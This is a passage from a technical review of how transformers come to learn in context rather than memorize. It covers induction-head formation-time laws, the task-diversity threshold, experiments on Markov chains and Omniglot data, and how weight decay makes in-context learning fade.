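dδ/dt ≈ (F₁ + βI log N)/(3N).

Both increase slowly while the loss barely changes. Once they are of order 1, the exponentials in the attention weights dominate, and the loss drops quickly as the network moves to the 2-Gen solution, which uses pair statistics.

Since β drifts faster than δ, it largely determines when the network reaches the cliff. If training scores only the prediction after the last of N states, the formation time is then proportional to N/log N. When training scores the prediction at every position, as is normal for language models, the network also learns from short contexts, where the dilution is milder. Averaging the push on β over all lengths up to N gives about (log N)²/(2N), so the formation time becomes proportional to 2N/(log N)². At N = 1,024, training at every position should be about 3.5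 times as fast as training on the last position alone.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed the N/log N law in the stripped-down model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. They trained the transformer using gradient descent with momentum and gave it a relative positional bias, which is a learned attention score for each relative distance.

They also tested the mechanism by removing one of the two effects. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last state at random, which destroys the two-step correlation behind F₁ but leaves the long-range statistics intact. Without F₁, only β drives δ. Because β grows in proportion to t, the theory predicts that δ will grow as t² instead of t. In the simulations, β grew linearly with or without the change, while δ switched from linear to quadratic growth, as predicted.

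The induction head still forms in this altered task because the push on β remains and eventually moves δ too. Balanced labels hinder learning more in the one-layer task because they remove the only push.

### Other optimizers and positional encodings

How the formation time scales with N depends on the training method as well as the task. Gibson and colleagues restored learned embeddings, separate query, key and value matrices, and an MLP that produces the output to the model. With a relative positional bias and plain stochastic gradient descent, the formation times still followed the predicted curves. This is only moderate support, because each point comes from three seeds and the fitted curves include an adjustable constant.

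When Gibson and colleagues trained at every position with the AdamW optimizer, the time the circuit needed to form barely depended on context length. AdamW divides each weight's recent average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. If a longer context shrinks all the relevant gradients by the same factor, the factor cancels and the weights change just as fast. With training on the last position only, the circuit still took longer to form in longer contexts. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise in batches of 64 sequences, which does not shrink along with the signal.

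The laws failed for rotary positional encoding, a common method that represents position by rotating the query and key vectors. With this method, position and content pass through the same weights, so δ can't grow separately, and the theory doesn't describe what happens.

The size of the initial weights also affects how long the circuit takes to form. In a full transformer, β is a product of several matrices, and larger matrices amplify the effect of a given gradient. When Gibson and colleagues started from large weights, β grew much faster but still linearly, and δ grew quadratically even on the unaltered data. When they started from small weights, neither β nor δ followed a simple law.

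These limits apply to the transformer in which Gibson and colleagues measured the lower and upper thresholds, because it uses both AdamW and rotary encoding. The theory explains why an induction head forms abruptly and what could start its growth, but the formation time for that transformer has to be measured.

### Why another derivation gives a quadratic law

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a much steeper law, in which the time an induction head takes to form grows as N², where N is the number of item-label pairs in a sequence. As in the one-layer case, a query follows the pairs, but here items and labels are separate tokens. Every sequence uses new random vectors for both, which rules out memorization.

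The derivation assumes that all weights start at exactly zero and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these assumptions, a two-layer transformer with 28D² weights, where D is the number of components in each vector, can change in only 19 independent ways during training, each described by one number. In experiments, three of these numbers account for the induction head. Training only those three gives nearly the same loss curve, and the induction head forms slightly faster.

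The three numbers emerge in a fixed order:

1. The output strength γ grows first, in a time proportional to N. Even with untrained attention, the average of the whole context contains the correct label with a weight of about 1/N, so it is a little better than predicting nothing.
2. The matching strength β follows, after a time proportional to N². The second layer has to find the correct label by the record of its item, but the untrained first layer leaves only a faint record, with a strength of about 1/N. The label itself receives only about 1/N of the second layer's attention. The two dilutions multiply.
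3. The strength α, with which each label attends to its own item in the first layer, comes last. With the other two in place, it has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

In all these tasks, the network first learns to use an unselective average of the context. Depending on the task, this average is the mean label, an even split between two labels, or the frequency of each state. Selective attention then develops from that average. The tasks differ in how much the correct match affects it.

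In the one-layer task, item and label share a token, so only one dilution occurs and the formation time is proportional to N. The formation time was also linear in N in Nguyen and Reddy's two-layer transformer, because the extra layer had no separate label to connect to its item.

In Markov chains, the first layer's records are also faint, but the current state has typically occurred many times before. With ten states and N = 1,000, there are about 100 earlier occurrences, and the position after each one contributes to the push on β. Together, these contributions offset most of the second dilution. In the quadratic derivation, each item occurs only once before the query, so the whole signal has to come from a single position.

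That derivation also assumes that the query always refers to the last pair, where the record is faintest because the first layer has averaged over almost all of the context. If the query were equally likely to refer to any pair, the same counting suggests a time proportional to N²/log N. This assumption therefore lengthens the time by a factor of log N, while the single occurrence lengthens it by nearly a factor of N. The derivation also uses a squared-error loss and random position codes, but the two dilutions explain the quadratic law without them.

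The laws imply very different costs for longer contexts:

| Task and training | Formation time grows as | Increase from N = 256 to N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| item and label in one token | N | 4-fold |
| Markov chains, last position only | N/log N | 3.2-fold |
| Markov chains, every position | N/(log N)² | 2.6-fold |
| Markov chains, every position, AdamW and relative positional bias | roughly constant | little or none |
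| item and label in separate tokens, each item shown once | N² | 16-fold |

No single law in N therefore holds for all induction circuits. Predicting how context length affects whether a model memorizes or forms an induction circuit requires knowing how often the relevant item recurs, whether the item and its label share a token, and which optimizer is used.

### Why the number of items drops out

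None of these formulas contains K, because a matching head compares the query with the context and needs no information about the particular item. Every training sequence contributes to the same few numbers. For example, a sequence that queries item 17 strengthens the same β and w that the network will later use for item 5,000. Adding items therefore doesn't slow the head's formation the way it slows memorization.

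The same holds for Markov chains. F₁ and I are averages over the chains in the training set, and they approach fixed values as the set grows, so the push on δ and β is about as strong with thousands of chains as with hundreds. Gibson and colleagues report that above the lower threshold, the time at which 2-Gen appears does not depend on K.

The one-layer derivation assumes that the query's item appears only once among the context pairs, so it would change if K were very small. If each pair is drawn at random from K items, a context of 100 pairs contains on average 99/K extra copies of the query's item. That is about 0.1 for K = 1,000 but about 1 for K = 100, and at K = 100 the extra copies would strengthen the signal for matching.

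At larger K, the number of items can affect how the head forms only through c₁. While c₁ stays close to 1/2, the head takes the same time to form with 50,000 items as with an unlimited supply.

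## Where does the boundary fall, and why is it sharp?

The matching head needs a certain amount of error to learn from, and memorization uses that error up. With unlimited items, the head takes T = N√(2π) e^(−β₀) steps to form. With K items, the error that the MLP leaves over all of training lets the head learn as much as it would in I_K(∞) steps at full speed. The head eventually forms if I_K(∞) exceeds T, and never forms if I_K(∞) is less than T. I_K(∞) grows with K and T doesn't, so the two are equal at a single task diversity, the threshold K*.

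### How each memorized item slows the head

In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the head's contribution equals the probability assigned to the wrong label. By the chain rule, this probability also multiplies the slopes with respect to w and β. While the head is weak, the probability depends almost entirely on how well the MLP has memorized the queried item. Its average over all K items is c₁, so c₁ appears as a factor in both of the head's growth equations.

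Suppose K is 10,000 and the MLP has memorized 6,000 of the items perfectly but is still at chance on the other 4,000. A sequence that queries a memorized item contributes nothing to the head's gradient, while a sequence that queries any other item contributes as much as it did at the start. The average c₁ is 0.2, so the head learns at 40 per cent of full speed. It would learn at the same speed if the MLP assigned a probability of 0.8 to the correct label for every item.

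The rise in c₂ during memorization matters much less. Holding c₂ at 1 throughout makes the formation time about 20% longer than the formula gives, compared with about 10% for c₂ = 1/2.

Memorization slows the head's formation gradually from the first steps of training, but the head hardly affects early memorization. With 100 pairs in the context, the head barely changes the answers during the first 90 per cent of its formation time, and the MLP still receives at least 96 per cent of the error signal it would get without the head. When the head forms, the error available to the MLP collapses, and memorization slows abruptly.

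### What moves the threshold

The measured scaling law for memorization is I_K(∞) = A K^ν, where A is a constant and ν is about 0.7. Setting this equal to T and solving for K gives

K* = (√(2π)/A)^(1/ν) · N^(1/ν) · e^(−β₀/ν).

Like the formula for the formation time, this one predicts how K* changes but not its actual value. With ν = 0.7, the exponent 1/ν is about 1.43:

| Change | Formation time | K* |
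|---|---|---|
| context length N doubles | doubles | 2.7 times as high |
| context length N halves | halves | 63 per cent lower |
| β₀ falls by 0.1 | 11 per cent longer | 15 per cent higher |
| β₀ rises by 0.1 | 10 per cent shorter | 13 per cent lower |
| β₀ falls by 0.5 | 65 per cent longer | twice as high |

K* changes by a larger factor than the formation time because memorization time grows more slowly than K. The training set needs 2.7 times as many items for the MLP to take twice as long to memorize it. If memorization time were proportional to K, as dilution alone would imply, K* would only double when N doubles.

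The same reasoning applies to any other law for the formation time. If the formation time grew as N², as in the derivation where items and labels occupy separate tokens, and memorization still followed the 0.7 law, doubling the context would raise K* about sevenfold.

Multiplying every weight's learning rate by the same factor should not change K*, provided the steps remain small, because it scales both times equally. Training longer doesn't help below K* either, since I_K(∞) already includes the error from unlimited training.

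### Why the head forms early or not at all

Above K*, the head forms at the step where I_K(t) reaches T. How long that takes depends on the shape of the error curve. Nguyen and Reddy measured the real curves numerically, but a simple formula shows the effect more clearly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the MLP's error decays exponentially:

c₁(t) = ½ e^(−t/τ).

Summing this error gives I(t) = τ(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It levels off at τ, so τ is the memorization time. Setting I(t) = T and solving for t gives the step at which the head forms:

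t = −τ ln(1 − T/τ).

If memorization time grows as K^0.7, each value of τ also corresponds to a distance from the threshold:

| Memorization time τ | Task diversity K | Head forms at |
|---|---|---|
| 10T | 27 K* | 1.05T |
| 2T | 2.7 K* | 1.4T |
| 1.1T | 1.15 K* | 2.6T |
| 1.01T | 1.014 K* | 4.7T |
| below T | below K* | never |

Far above the threshold K*, memorization barely delays the head. The head forms late only in runs that fall in a very narrow range just above K*, and at K* itself the delay becomes infinite.

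Formation times differ between random seeds, so at a task diversity near the threshold, some seeds have T below τ and others have T above it. If β₀ again varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is chosen so that the median seed has T = τ, half of the seeds never form the head. About 46 per cent form it within 3τ steps, and only 4 per cent form it later. Of the seeds that succeed, half do so within 1.25τ. A histogram of formation times would show a cluster of early successes, a thin tail, and a large group of runs in which the head never formed.

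Partial success is also rare. If a seed falls short by a tenth, so that I(∞) is 0.9T, the head stops where it would normally be after 90 per cent of its formation time, with less than 4 per cent of its attention on the copy. That is too little to solve a sequence of new items, especially since the MLP by then gives confident but arbitrary scores to items it has never seen. The head grows so abruptly at the end of its formation that small and large shortfalls produce almost the same result in a test of ICL.

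The exponential curve probably exaggerates the gap. If the MLP learns its last few items slowly, the real error has a longer tail, and the head can form late in more seeds.

The switch is a sharp threshold for a single seed, but the average over many seeds changes more gradually because each seed has its own K*. With the same spread in β₀, about one seed in six would form the head at half the median K*, and about five in six at twice the median. This mixed zone would span a factor of four, which still looks narrow on a plot covering several powers of ten.

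### Testing the formula in the one-layer transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested these predictions in their full one-layer transformer. This is a real test because they proposed the simplified model as a description of the transformer's behaviour and didn't derive it from the transformer. In the transformer, the head's output passes through the MLP, so the two solutions are not guaranteed to stay separate.

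The transformer was trained at several context lengths N and many task diversities K. At every context length, ICL accuracy rose sharply from chance to near-perfect as K increased. The transition point K*, located by fitting an S-shaped curve to the accuracies, grew as N^1.41. The predicted exponent was 1.43.

The prediction came from the separately trained MLPs, so Nguyen and Reddy did not adjust it to fit the transformer. The agreement to within 0.02 is partly luck, since ν is known only to be about 0.7. Any value from 0.65 to 0.75 would round to 0.7, so the predicted exponent could be anywhere between 1.33 and 1.54. The measurement is still precise enough to rule out an exponent of 1, which would follow from a memorization time proportional to K.

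In the experiments, the threshold value of K rose with context length while the size of the MLP stayed the same. A storage limit alone would not explain this rise. The model predicts the label of only one item per training sequence, however many pairs the context contains, so a longer context gives the MLP nothing more to store.

The separately trained MLPs also test capacity directly. They memorized up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, which is roughly the threshold at N = 100, and their summed error was finite even at 50,000. Finite summed error is what matters for the head, so in that sense this MLP could memorize sets well above the threshold if it had enough time. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity matters in other networks.

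To test the predicted split between seeds, they trained about 250 seeds at K = 9,666 for up to about 450,000 steps. Most runs either acquired ICL early or did not acquire it before the limit. Kirsch and colleagues had observed a similar division in the final accuracy of their digit classifiers. The kinetic account also predicts that most successful runs should acquire ICL early. The other runs might have acquired it with more training, but if they were merely slow, the histogram should show many formation times spread out towards the limit.

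The split of runs into two groups is weaker evidence for the detailed equations than the exponent is, because any process in which one solution forms abruptly and either solution then blocks the other would produce it. The exponent depends on how fast each circuit learns, so fewer other processes would produce the same value.

### The boundary for Markov chains

In the Markov-chain task, Gibson and colleagues found that below the lower threshold K₁*, the network moves from the 1-Gen plateau to 1-Mem, which uses state frequencies to choose among the stored chains. The induction head therefore competes with 1-Mem at this boundary, and the more accurate 2-Mem solution develops later.

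To locate the boundary, Gibson and colleagues measured how much of the second layer's attention goes to states that follow earlier occurrences of the current state. This share rises only when an induction head forms. They counted the head as present if the share exceeded 0.45 at any time during 10,000 training steps, and estimated that the smallest task diversity K at which this happened was K₁* ≈ 94. As a check, they measured the lowest loss each network reached on new chains, which dropped sharply at the same K.

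They then trained 64 seeds at K = 94 on the same set of chains. The induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps, again with few cases in between. Because every seed used the same chains, this split must come from the initial weights or the random choice of training sequences.

The difference between 94 chains and 10,000 items is weak evidence about the relative speed of the two induction circuits. A chain over ten states has 90 independent transition probabilities, while an item has one of two labels. The networks, context lengths and optimizers also differ.

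The one-layer equations don't carry over directly to this task. There, suppression works because the MLP can reduce the probability of the wrong label almost to zero. In a Markov chain the next state is random, so even a network that knows the chain exactly gives substantial probability to states that don't occur. Gibson and colleagues offer a different picture of the competition. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

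P = ϑ P_a + (1 − ϑ) P_b.

Circuits a and b assign probabilities P_a and P_b to the actual next state. The gate ϑ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much circuit a counts. The slope of the loss −log P with respect to ϑ is −(P_a − P_b)/P, so gradient descent raises ϑ when a predicts better and lowers it when b does.

The gate also controls how fast each circuit learns. The gradient for the weights of a contains the factor ϑ, and the gradient for the weights of b contains 1 − ϑ. At ϑ = 0.5 these factors are equal. If a small early advantage for a moves the gate to 0.9, a's factor is nine times b's, so a improves faster and raises the gate further. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits, it can settle on the one that leads early, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

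Park and colleagues had already concluded from the same task that ICL is best regarded as a mixture of different algorithms. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, also start from a gate that chooses between an in-weight and an in-context predictor, and use it to study which properties of the data make ICL emerge and later disappear. (The lead author is not the Chan whose task Nguyen and Reddy adapted.)

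The argument assumes that the two circuits have separate weights, which is only partly true here. The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence in the 1-Mem solution but attends to the previous state in the 2-Gen solution. It can't fully do both at once, so the circuits may compete for this layer as well as for the gradient.

### Slowing only the induction head

The kinetic account predicts that K₁* will rise if the induction head learns more slowly, even if nothing else changes. Gibson and colleagues tested this by reducing the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state to a tenth of its usual size. They split the attention weight on that state into two parts. One tenth passes the gradient back as usual, and the gradient calculation treats the other nine tenths as a constant. The two parts add up to the original weight, so the network still computes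 the same output.

They also trained ten times as long, so that an induction head that formed late would still count. K₁* roughly doubled. In separate runs at small and large K, they checked that the change had delayed the induction head without affecting the learning of 1-Mem.

A tenfold smaller gradient need not make the head take ten times as long to form. The change does not affect the gradient on the second layer's attention weights, and in the theory the second layer's matching strength mainly determines when the head forms. If memorization time grew as K^0.7 for chains too, a doubled K₁* would correspond to a formation time only about 1.6 times as long. This is a rough estimate, because Nguyen and Reddy measured that exponent for random labels.

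The result rules out any explanation in which K₁* depends only on what the network can represent. The altered network has the same architecture and makes the same predictions for any given weights, so it could store just as many chains as before.

It also answers the more specific objection that a network could switch from 1-Mem to 2-Gen without any race. Gibson and colleagues calculated the training loss of the four ideal predictors at different task diversities. The loss of 1-Mem rises with K, even though 1-Mem stores every chain perfectly, because state frequencies alone can't identify one chain among many similar ones. The loss of 2-Gen hardly changes, so the two curves cross, and 2-Gen is the better predictor at K above the crossing. A network that always moved to the better predictor would therefore make the switch as K increased.

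Slowing the head moved the threshold K₁* without changing either loss curve, so the crossing alone does not determine K₁*. The crossing may still contribute. As K grows, 1-Mem becomes slower to learn and less accurate once learned, and both changes favor the induction head. The drop in accuracy doesn't occur in the one-layer task, because an MLP that has stored every label is perfectly accurate at any K.

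This experiment can't show how the faster circuit blocks the slower one. With the extra time, 1-Mem could receive most of the gradient, as in the gating argument. It could also start using the first attention layer in its own way, which the induction head would then have to undo.

### Supplying the chain's identity

Gibson and colleagues also tried to speed up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, so it didn't have to learn to recognize the chain. The network learned a 64-dimensional vector for each chain, and they added the vector for each sequence's true chain to the input of the second MLP.

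K₁* rose about tenfold. Memorization at small K became faster, as intended, while the induction head at large K formed at its usual speed.

This result shows that memorization can keep the induction head from forming below K₁* even when the data are varied enough to teach it. For example, the unaltered network forms an induction head when it trains on 200 chains. With the identity supplied, the threshold rises well above 200 chains, and the head no longer forms. The sequences are the same in both cases and contain enough information to learn the head, so it must be the improvement in memorization that prevents it from forming.

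The tenfold rise is less clear evidence about speed, because the intervention changes more than how fast the network memorizes. It also gives the network the chain's identity, which the sequence alone doesn't provide, particularly near the start, when there are too few states to identify the chain. A network that has this information and has stored the chain's transition probabilities predicts better than any of the four ideal predictors can. The crossing between 1-Mem and 2-Gen then no longer applies, because using the true transition probabilities beats estimating them at any K. Part of the rise in K₁* may therefore come from memorization being more accurate, not just faster.

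The intervention also adds storage. It gives each chain 64 new trainable numbers, compared with the 90 probabilities that describe the chain, so the added vectors could hold much of what the network would otherwise have to store in its MLPs. The experiment alone therefore can't rule out a storage limit. The unaltered network is better evidence against one, because it eventually memorizes the chains at task diversities between the two thresholds.

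Both interventions favour memorization and raise K₁*, as the account predicts. By the same account, K₁* should fall if the network memorizes more slowly or forms the induction head faster. Slowing memorization through the gradient alone would be a particularly informative test, since it would give the network no new information or storage.

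## How do the properties of the data shift the outcome?

An induction circuit forms if its formation time is shorter than the memorization time, so the training data can shift the outcome by changing either time. Before anyone measured these times, researchers had found several properties of the data that affect the outcome.

### The original experiments

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied why language models learn in context without being trained to. They built sequences from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image that a 12-layer transformer had to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the label.

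In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight context images. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't find the answer by picking the most common label. In the other sequences, the context characters were random and almost never included the query's. The team tested ICL and IWL much as Nguyen and Reddy later did.

Increasing the share of bursty sequences, the variation among images of one character, or the number of character classes (from 100 to 1,600) improved ICL and worsened IWL. Rotating and mirroring the images to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects. ICL required both burstiness and many classes. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never learned in context on these data.

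*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers followed by an MLP. The items were noisy copies of K random class vectors, and each class had one of 32 labels. The network first learned to guess among the eight labels in the context, and its accuracy then jumped as an induction head formed. A reduced model, with only the MLP and two attention parameters, depended on the data in the same way.

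Reddy suggested that the network learns to memorize and to use the context independently, at different rates, until no loss is left. To check that the network had the capacity for both, Reddy trained it on a mix of sequences it could solve only from the context and sequences that required memory. The network learned both solutions with 256 classes, so limited capacity did not cause the trade-off on ordinary data at that size.

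### More classes

Adding classes lengthens the memorization time. In the Omniglot experiments, the network with 1,600 classes memorized much more slowly than networks with fewer classes, even after the same number of exposures to each class. An MLP trained alone shows the opposite pattern, needing fewer presentations of each item when there are more items. The difference probably arises because the transformer with 1,600 classes had already learned to use the context, which left little error to drive memorization. The comparison of exposures doesn't test this explanation directly.

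The formation time may also depend on the number of classes if every class has its own label, because the induction head must learn to output each label it copies. When Bryan Chan and colleagues raised the number of rare classes in a synthetic task from 5 to 95, ICL became harder to start, possibly for this reason, although it then persisted in larger training sets. Reddy's task largely avoids the problem by keeping the number of labels at 32.

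### Repetition in the context

Repeating the query's class speeds up the induction circuit. If the context contains B copies of the query item, all with the same label, the useful signal in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer equations is B times as strong, and the formation time becomes

T = N√(2π) e^(−β₀)/B.

The copies don't help memorization, because the network has to predict only the query's label. Three copies would therefore cut the formation time to a third and, with ν = 0.7, lower K* to about a fifth. This prediction extends their formula, and they did not test it.

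A proof for a two-layer network supports the factor of B. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient on the induction head is proportional to the number of times the relevant pair appears, if the context is much longer than this number.

The share of bursty sequences has a different effect from the number of copies. In a sequence that isn't bursty, the context doesn't contain the query's class, so the network can learn from it only by memorizing. A lower share of bursty sequences therefore slows the induction head but not memorization. It also keeps memorization going after the head has formed, because the head can't reduce the error on sequences that aren't bursty. In Reddy's standard task, the network always ended up memorizing if some of the sequences were not bursty. Stephanie Chan and colleagues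 found ICL with 90 per cent bursty sequences, but some of their networks moved towards memorization as training continued.

### Variation within a class

Stephanie Chan and colleagues were surprised that harder classes favoured ICL. They compared three kinds of class: a single image, the same image with random pixel noise, and all 20 drawings. Variation slows memorization, which has to assign the same label to everything in a class. But variation also makes it harder to match the query to its class in the context.

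The one-layer equations give a rough estimate of how much variation within a class slows the formation of the induction circuit by weakening matches. In Reddy's task, an item is a class vector plus ε times a random vector, rescaled to a length of about one. Two items of the same class then have a similarity of 1/(1 + ε²) instead of 1. With β₀ = 0, this lower similarity multiplies the formation time by 1 + ε², which adds 1 per cent at ε = 0.1 and doubles the time at ε = 1. Variation helps the induction circuit only if it slows memorization by a larger factor, as it evidently did in these experiments.

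Labels that change from one sequence to the next give the induction circuit a more lasting advantage. In another Omniglot experiment, each character had several possible labels, with one used throughout each sequence. ICL was stronger when characters had more possible labels. Memorization can narrow the answer to a character's possible labels but can't determine which one applies in the current sequence, so its error never reaches zero and I_K(t) grows without limit.

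### Skewed frequencies

In the Omniglot experiments described so far, every class was equally common. Word frequencies in natural language follow Zipf's law, falling roughly as rank^(−α) with α close to 1. Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained networks on 12,800 classes with various values of α. At α = 0, where all classes are equally common, the network learned in context and memorized nothing. At α = 1, it did well on ICL and also memorized the ten most common classes. At higher α, ICL disappeared. Without help from the context, accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at chance for every α.

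Nguyen and Reddy argue that if α is at most 1, items too rare to be memorized dominate the loss. I_K(t) then never converges, so the induction circuit eventually forms. They did not test this argument, and it needs a qualification when the list of items is finite.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the MLP memorizes an item all at once after 50 queries about it. An item with frequency p is then memorized after 50/p queries on average. Until then it contributes a fraction p of the error that drives the head. Its total contribution is p × 50/p = 50, whatever its frequency. With time counted in queries,

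I_K(∞) = 50K

for every α. Skew doesn't change the total error available to the head, but spreads it over a longer time. The table shows the effect for 10,000 items and a head that needs 100,000 queries at full speed:

| α | Share of queries about the 100 commonest items | Head forms after | Items memorized by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | 100,000 queries | none |
| 1 | 53 per cent | about 245,000 queries | about 500 |
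| 2 | 99.4 per cent | about 92 million queries | about 1,060 |

At α = 1, the network has memorized the 500 most common items by the time the induction head forms, and these account for about 69 per cent of queries. Error on the other 9,500 items trains the head to completion. Once the head works, little error is left on any item, so memorization stops. The network can then answer queries about any item when the context contains the answer, but only about the common items when it doesn't. Reddy gives the same explanation in words.

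The calculation also shows why α = 1 matters. If α is at most 1, the share of queries about any fixed number of common items shrinks towards zero as the list of items grows, so the average error stays high. At α = 2, the most common item alone still accounts for about 61 per cent of queries. Even then, I_K(t) never converges if the list is infinite, but it grows only as the square root of time, so a training run would probably end before the head formed.

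For a fixed number of items, skew delays the formation of the induction head, which fits the Omniglot experiment, where ICL was lost as α increased. A long tail of rare items favours ICL more than training on the common items alone, but no more than making all the items equally common.

### Tokens that never recur

I_K(t) certainly diverges if some tokens are impossible to memorize. Musat and colleagues study this case in a two-layer transformer without MLPs that has to complete a pair of tokens shown earlier in the sequence. Common tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorize. Rare tokens make up a fraction f_r of queries, and each occurs in only one sequence. Common tokens also have a different partner in a fraction f_v of cases. Musat and colleagues call this variability, but it is more like the changing labels in the Omniglot experiment than like noisy images.

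They prove that once the network has memorized the usual partners, the average gradient on the induction head falls to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its original size. This is the fraction of queries for which the memorized answer is missing or wrong. With f_r = 0.05 and f_v = 0, the gradient falls to a twentieth, so the head takes about 20 times as long to form if memorization finishes early. If 10 per cent of the common queries also have an unusual partner, the fraction rises to 0.145 and the delay drops to about sevenfold.

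The result is exact only when memorization is fully confident and the vocabulary is very large, and the proof keeps the token embeddings and value matrices fixed. It describes the gradient after memorization has finished, so it doesn't predict which solution comes first. In the simulations, the induction head formed after memorization.

### Several possible induction heads

The data can favour in-context learning without determining which attention heads will carry it out. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such a network from different initial weights and found that the initial weights determined which of the three circuits came to dominate.

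The circuit that started strongest did not always win. When matching started strong in the circuit on layers 2 and 3, that circuit tended to win. But a strong start in the circuit on layers 1 and 2 seemed to help the circuit on layers 1 and 3. To win, the circuit on layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong start in both itself and the circuit on layers 2 and 3.

Musat and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the layers that circuits share. The two circuits that start in layer 1 both use its head to attend to the previous token, so each helps the other form. The circuit on layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers for different tasks. A strong start for it may suppress the circuit on layers 1 and 3, leaving the one on layers 1 and 2 to dominate. In Nguyen and Reddy's one-head model, a higher β₀ always speeds up the only available circuit, but when circuits share layers, an early advantage for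 one can help another.

### Choosing by error instead of speed

Bryan Chan and colleagues explain many of the same effects without using a formation time. For each input, their gate selects whichever predictor, memorizing or in-context, has the lower expected error on new data.

The memorizing predictor estimates the label of each item separately. After n examples of an item, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by roughly

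((C − 1)/2) · (log n)/n,

where C is the number of labels. With ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. The theory limits how sharply it can focus, so wrong labels always have some influence. In an example with eight context pairs, one of them with a wrong label, its loss can't fall below about 0.028. The context is therefore the better guide for a rare item, and memory becomes better after enough examples.

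This agrees with the speed account that many rare classes favour ICL and that a network can memorize common classes while relying on the context for rare ones. Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer with five common classes, which supplied 90 per cent of the queries, and five rare ones. They trained it for 50,000 steps on datasets of 64 to about a million sequences. ICL faded as the dataset grew, and sooner for the common classes. It did not fade when the items had twice as much noise. Nguyen and Reddy's model could also explain the difference between common and rare classes, because a strong memorized score outweighs the head's contribution.

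The same team fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where particular people live. When a prompt placed one of these people in a different city, the original model always gave the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. This shows that newly memorized facts can override an existing ability to use the context, but the experiment doesn't test which solution a network learns first.

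The two theories differ most clearly when both solutions can become almost perfect. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, attention can become sharp enough that wrong labels have almost no influence. Both solutions then reach nearly the same final error, so that error can't explain why the network still switches abruptly at K*. Bryan Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this case open.

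Their analysis also omits the time needed to learn the in-context predictor, so it doesn't explain why the threshold moved when Gibson and colleagues slowed only the induction head. Including the errors the predictor makes during learning would bring the two theories closer together, since a predictor that learns slowly makes more errors.

They also disagree about small datasets that the network sees many times. The network can soon fit such a dataset, noise included, which leaves no training error for an induction circuit to learn from. But its error on new examples stays high, so a gate controlled by that error would still favour the context. The experiment with ten classes included small datasets, but it can't settle the disagreement because each context contained only one pair. That pair's label was correct in 90 per cent of sequences, so the network could do well by copying it without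 learning to match anything.

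## Once induction has won, is memorization beaten or only delayed?

An induction circuit that forms first removes most of the prediction error, but some always remains. The remaining error keeps training the memorizing circuit, so memorization can still take over if training runs long enough.

### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used longer training runs to show that in-context learning (ICL) can fade after it emerges. The experiments returned to the Omniglot task under conditions that strongly favour ICL, with 1,600 character classes and only bursty sequences, so the context always contained the answer. The original experiments had ended after about 500,000 steps, while most of the new ones ran for 50 million.

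ICL accuracy rose to a peak and then slowly declined, while IWL accuracy gradually increased. The training loss fell throughout, so it didn't reveal the decline in ICL. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade, but only when some sequences required memorization, and no sequences in this experiment did.

Making the network deeper did not consistently help. ICL faded sooner when clusters of token embeddings from the LLaMA language models replaced the characters. More classes slowed the decline. With the total fixed at 256,000 labeled images, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved ICL better than 1,600 classes of 160. Moderately skewed class frequencies delayed both the rise of ICL and its decline. These results fit a kinetic account in which more classes slow memorization both before and after the induction circuit forms.

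### A readout that shrinks

In Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model, ICL fades because of weight decay, a common training technique that pulls weights towards zero. Weight decay on the readout strength w adds λw²/2 to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the pull.

Once the matching head gives nearly all its attention to the copy of the query, it adds w to the score of the correct label. If the MLP adds φ, the loss on that item is log(1 + e^(−φ−w)), which is close to e^(−φ) e^(−w) when the loss is small. Averaged over all items, this gives

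loss ≈ c₃ e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where c₃ is the average of e^(−φ). It starts near 1 and shrinks as the MLP stores labels.

The factor e^(−w) also multiplies the gradient that trains the MLP. At w = 5.2, the network gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.5 per cent for an item the MLP has not begun to memorize. That probability would be 50 per cent without the induction head, so the head makes the MLP learn the item about 95 times more slowly.

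Gradient descent changes w at the rate

dw/dt = c₃ e^(−w) − λw.

The first term is the benefit of a stronger readout, and the second is the pull of weight decay. They balance when w e^w = c₃/λ. The solution is w = W(c₃/λ), where W is the Lambert function, defined as the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. Memorization is so slow at this stage that w stays close to the balance point as c₃ falls. For λ = 10⁻³:

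| c₃ | Readout strength w | MLP's score φ for each item | Loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.0034 |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

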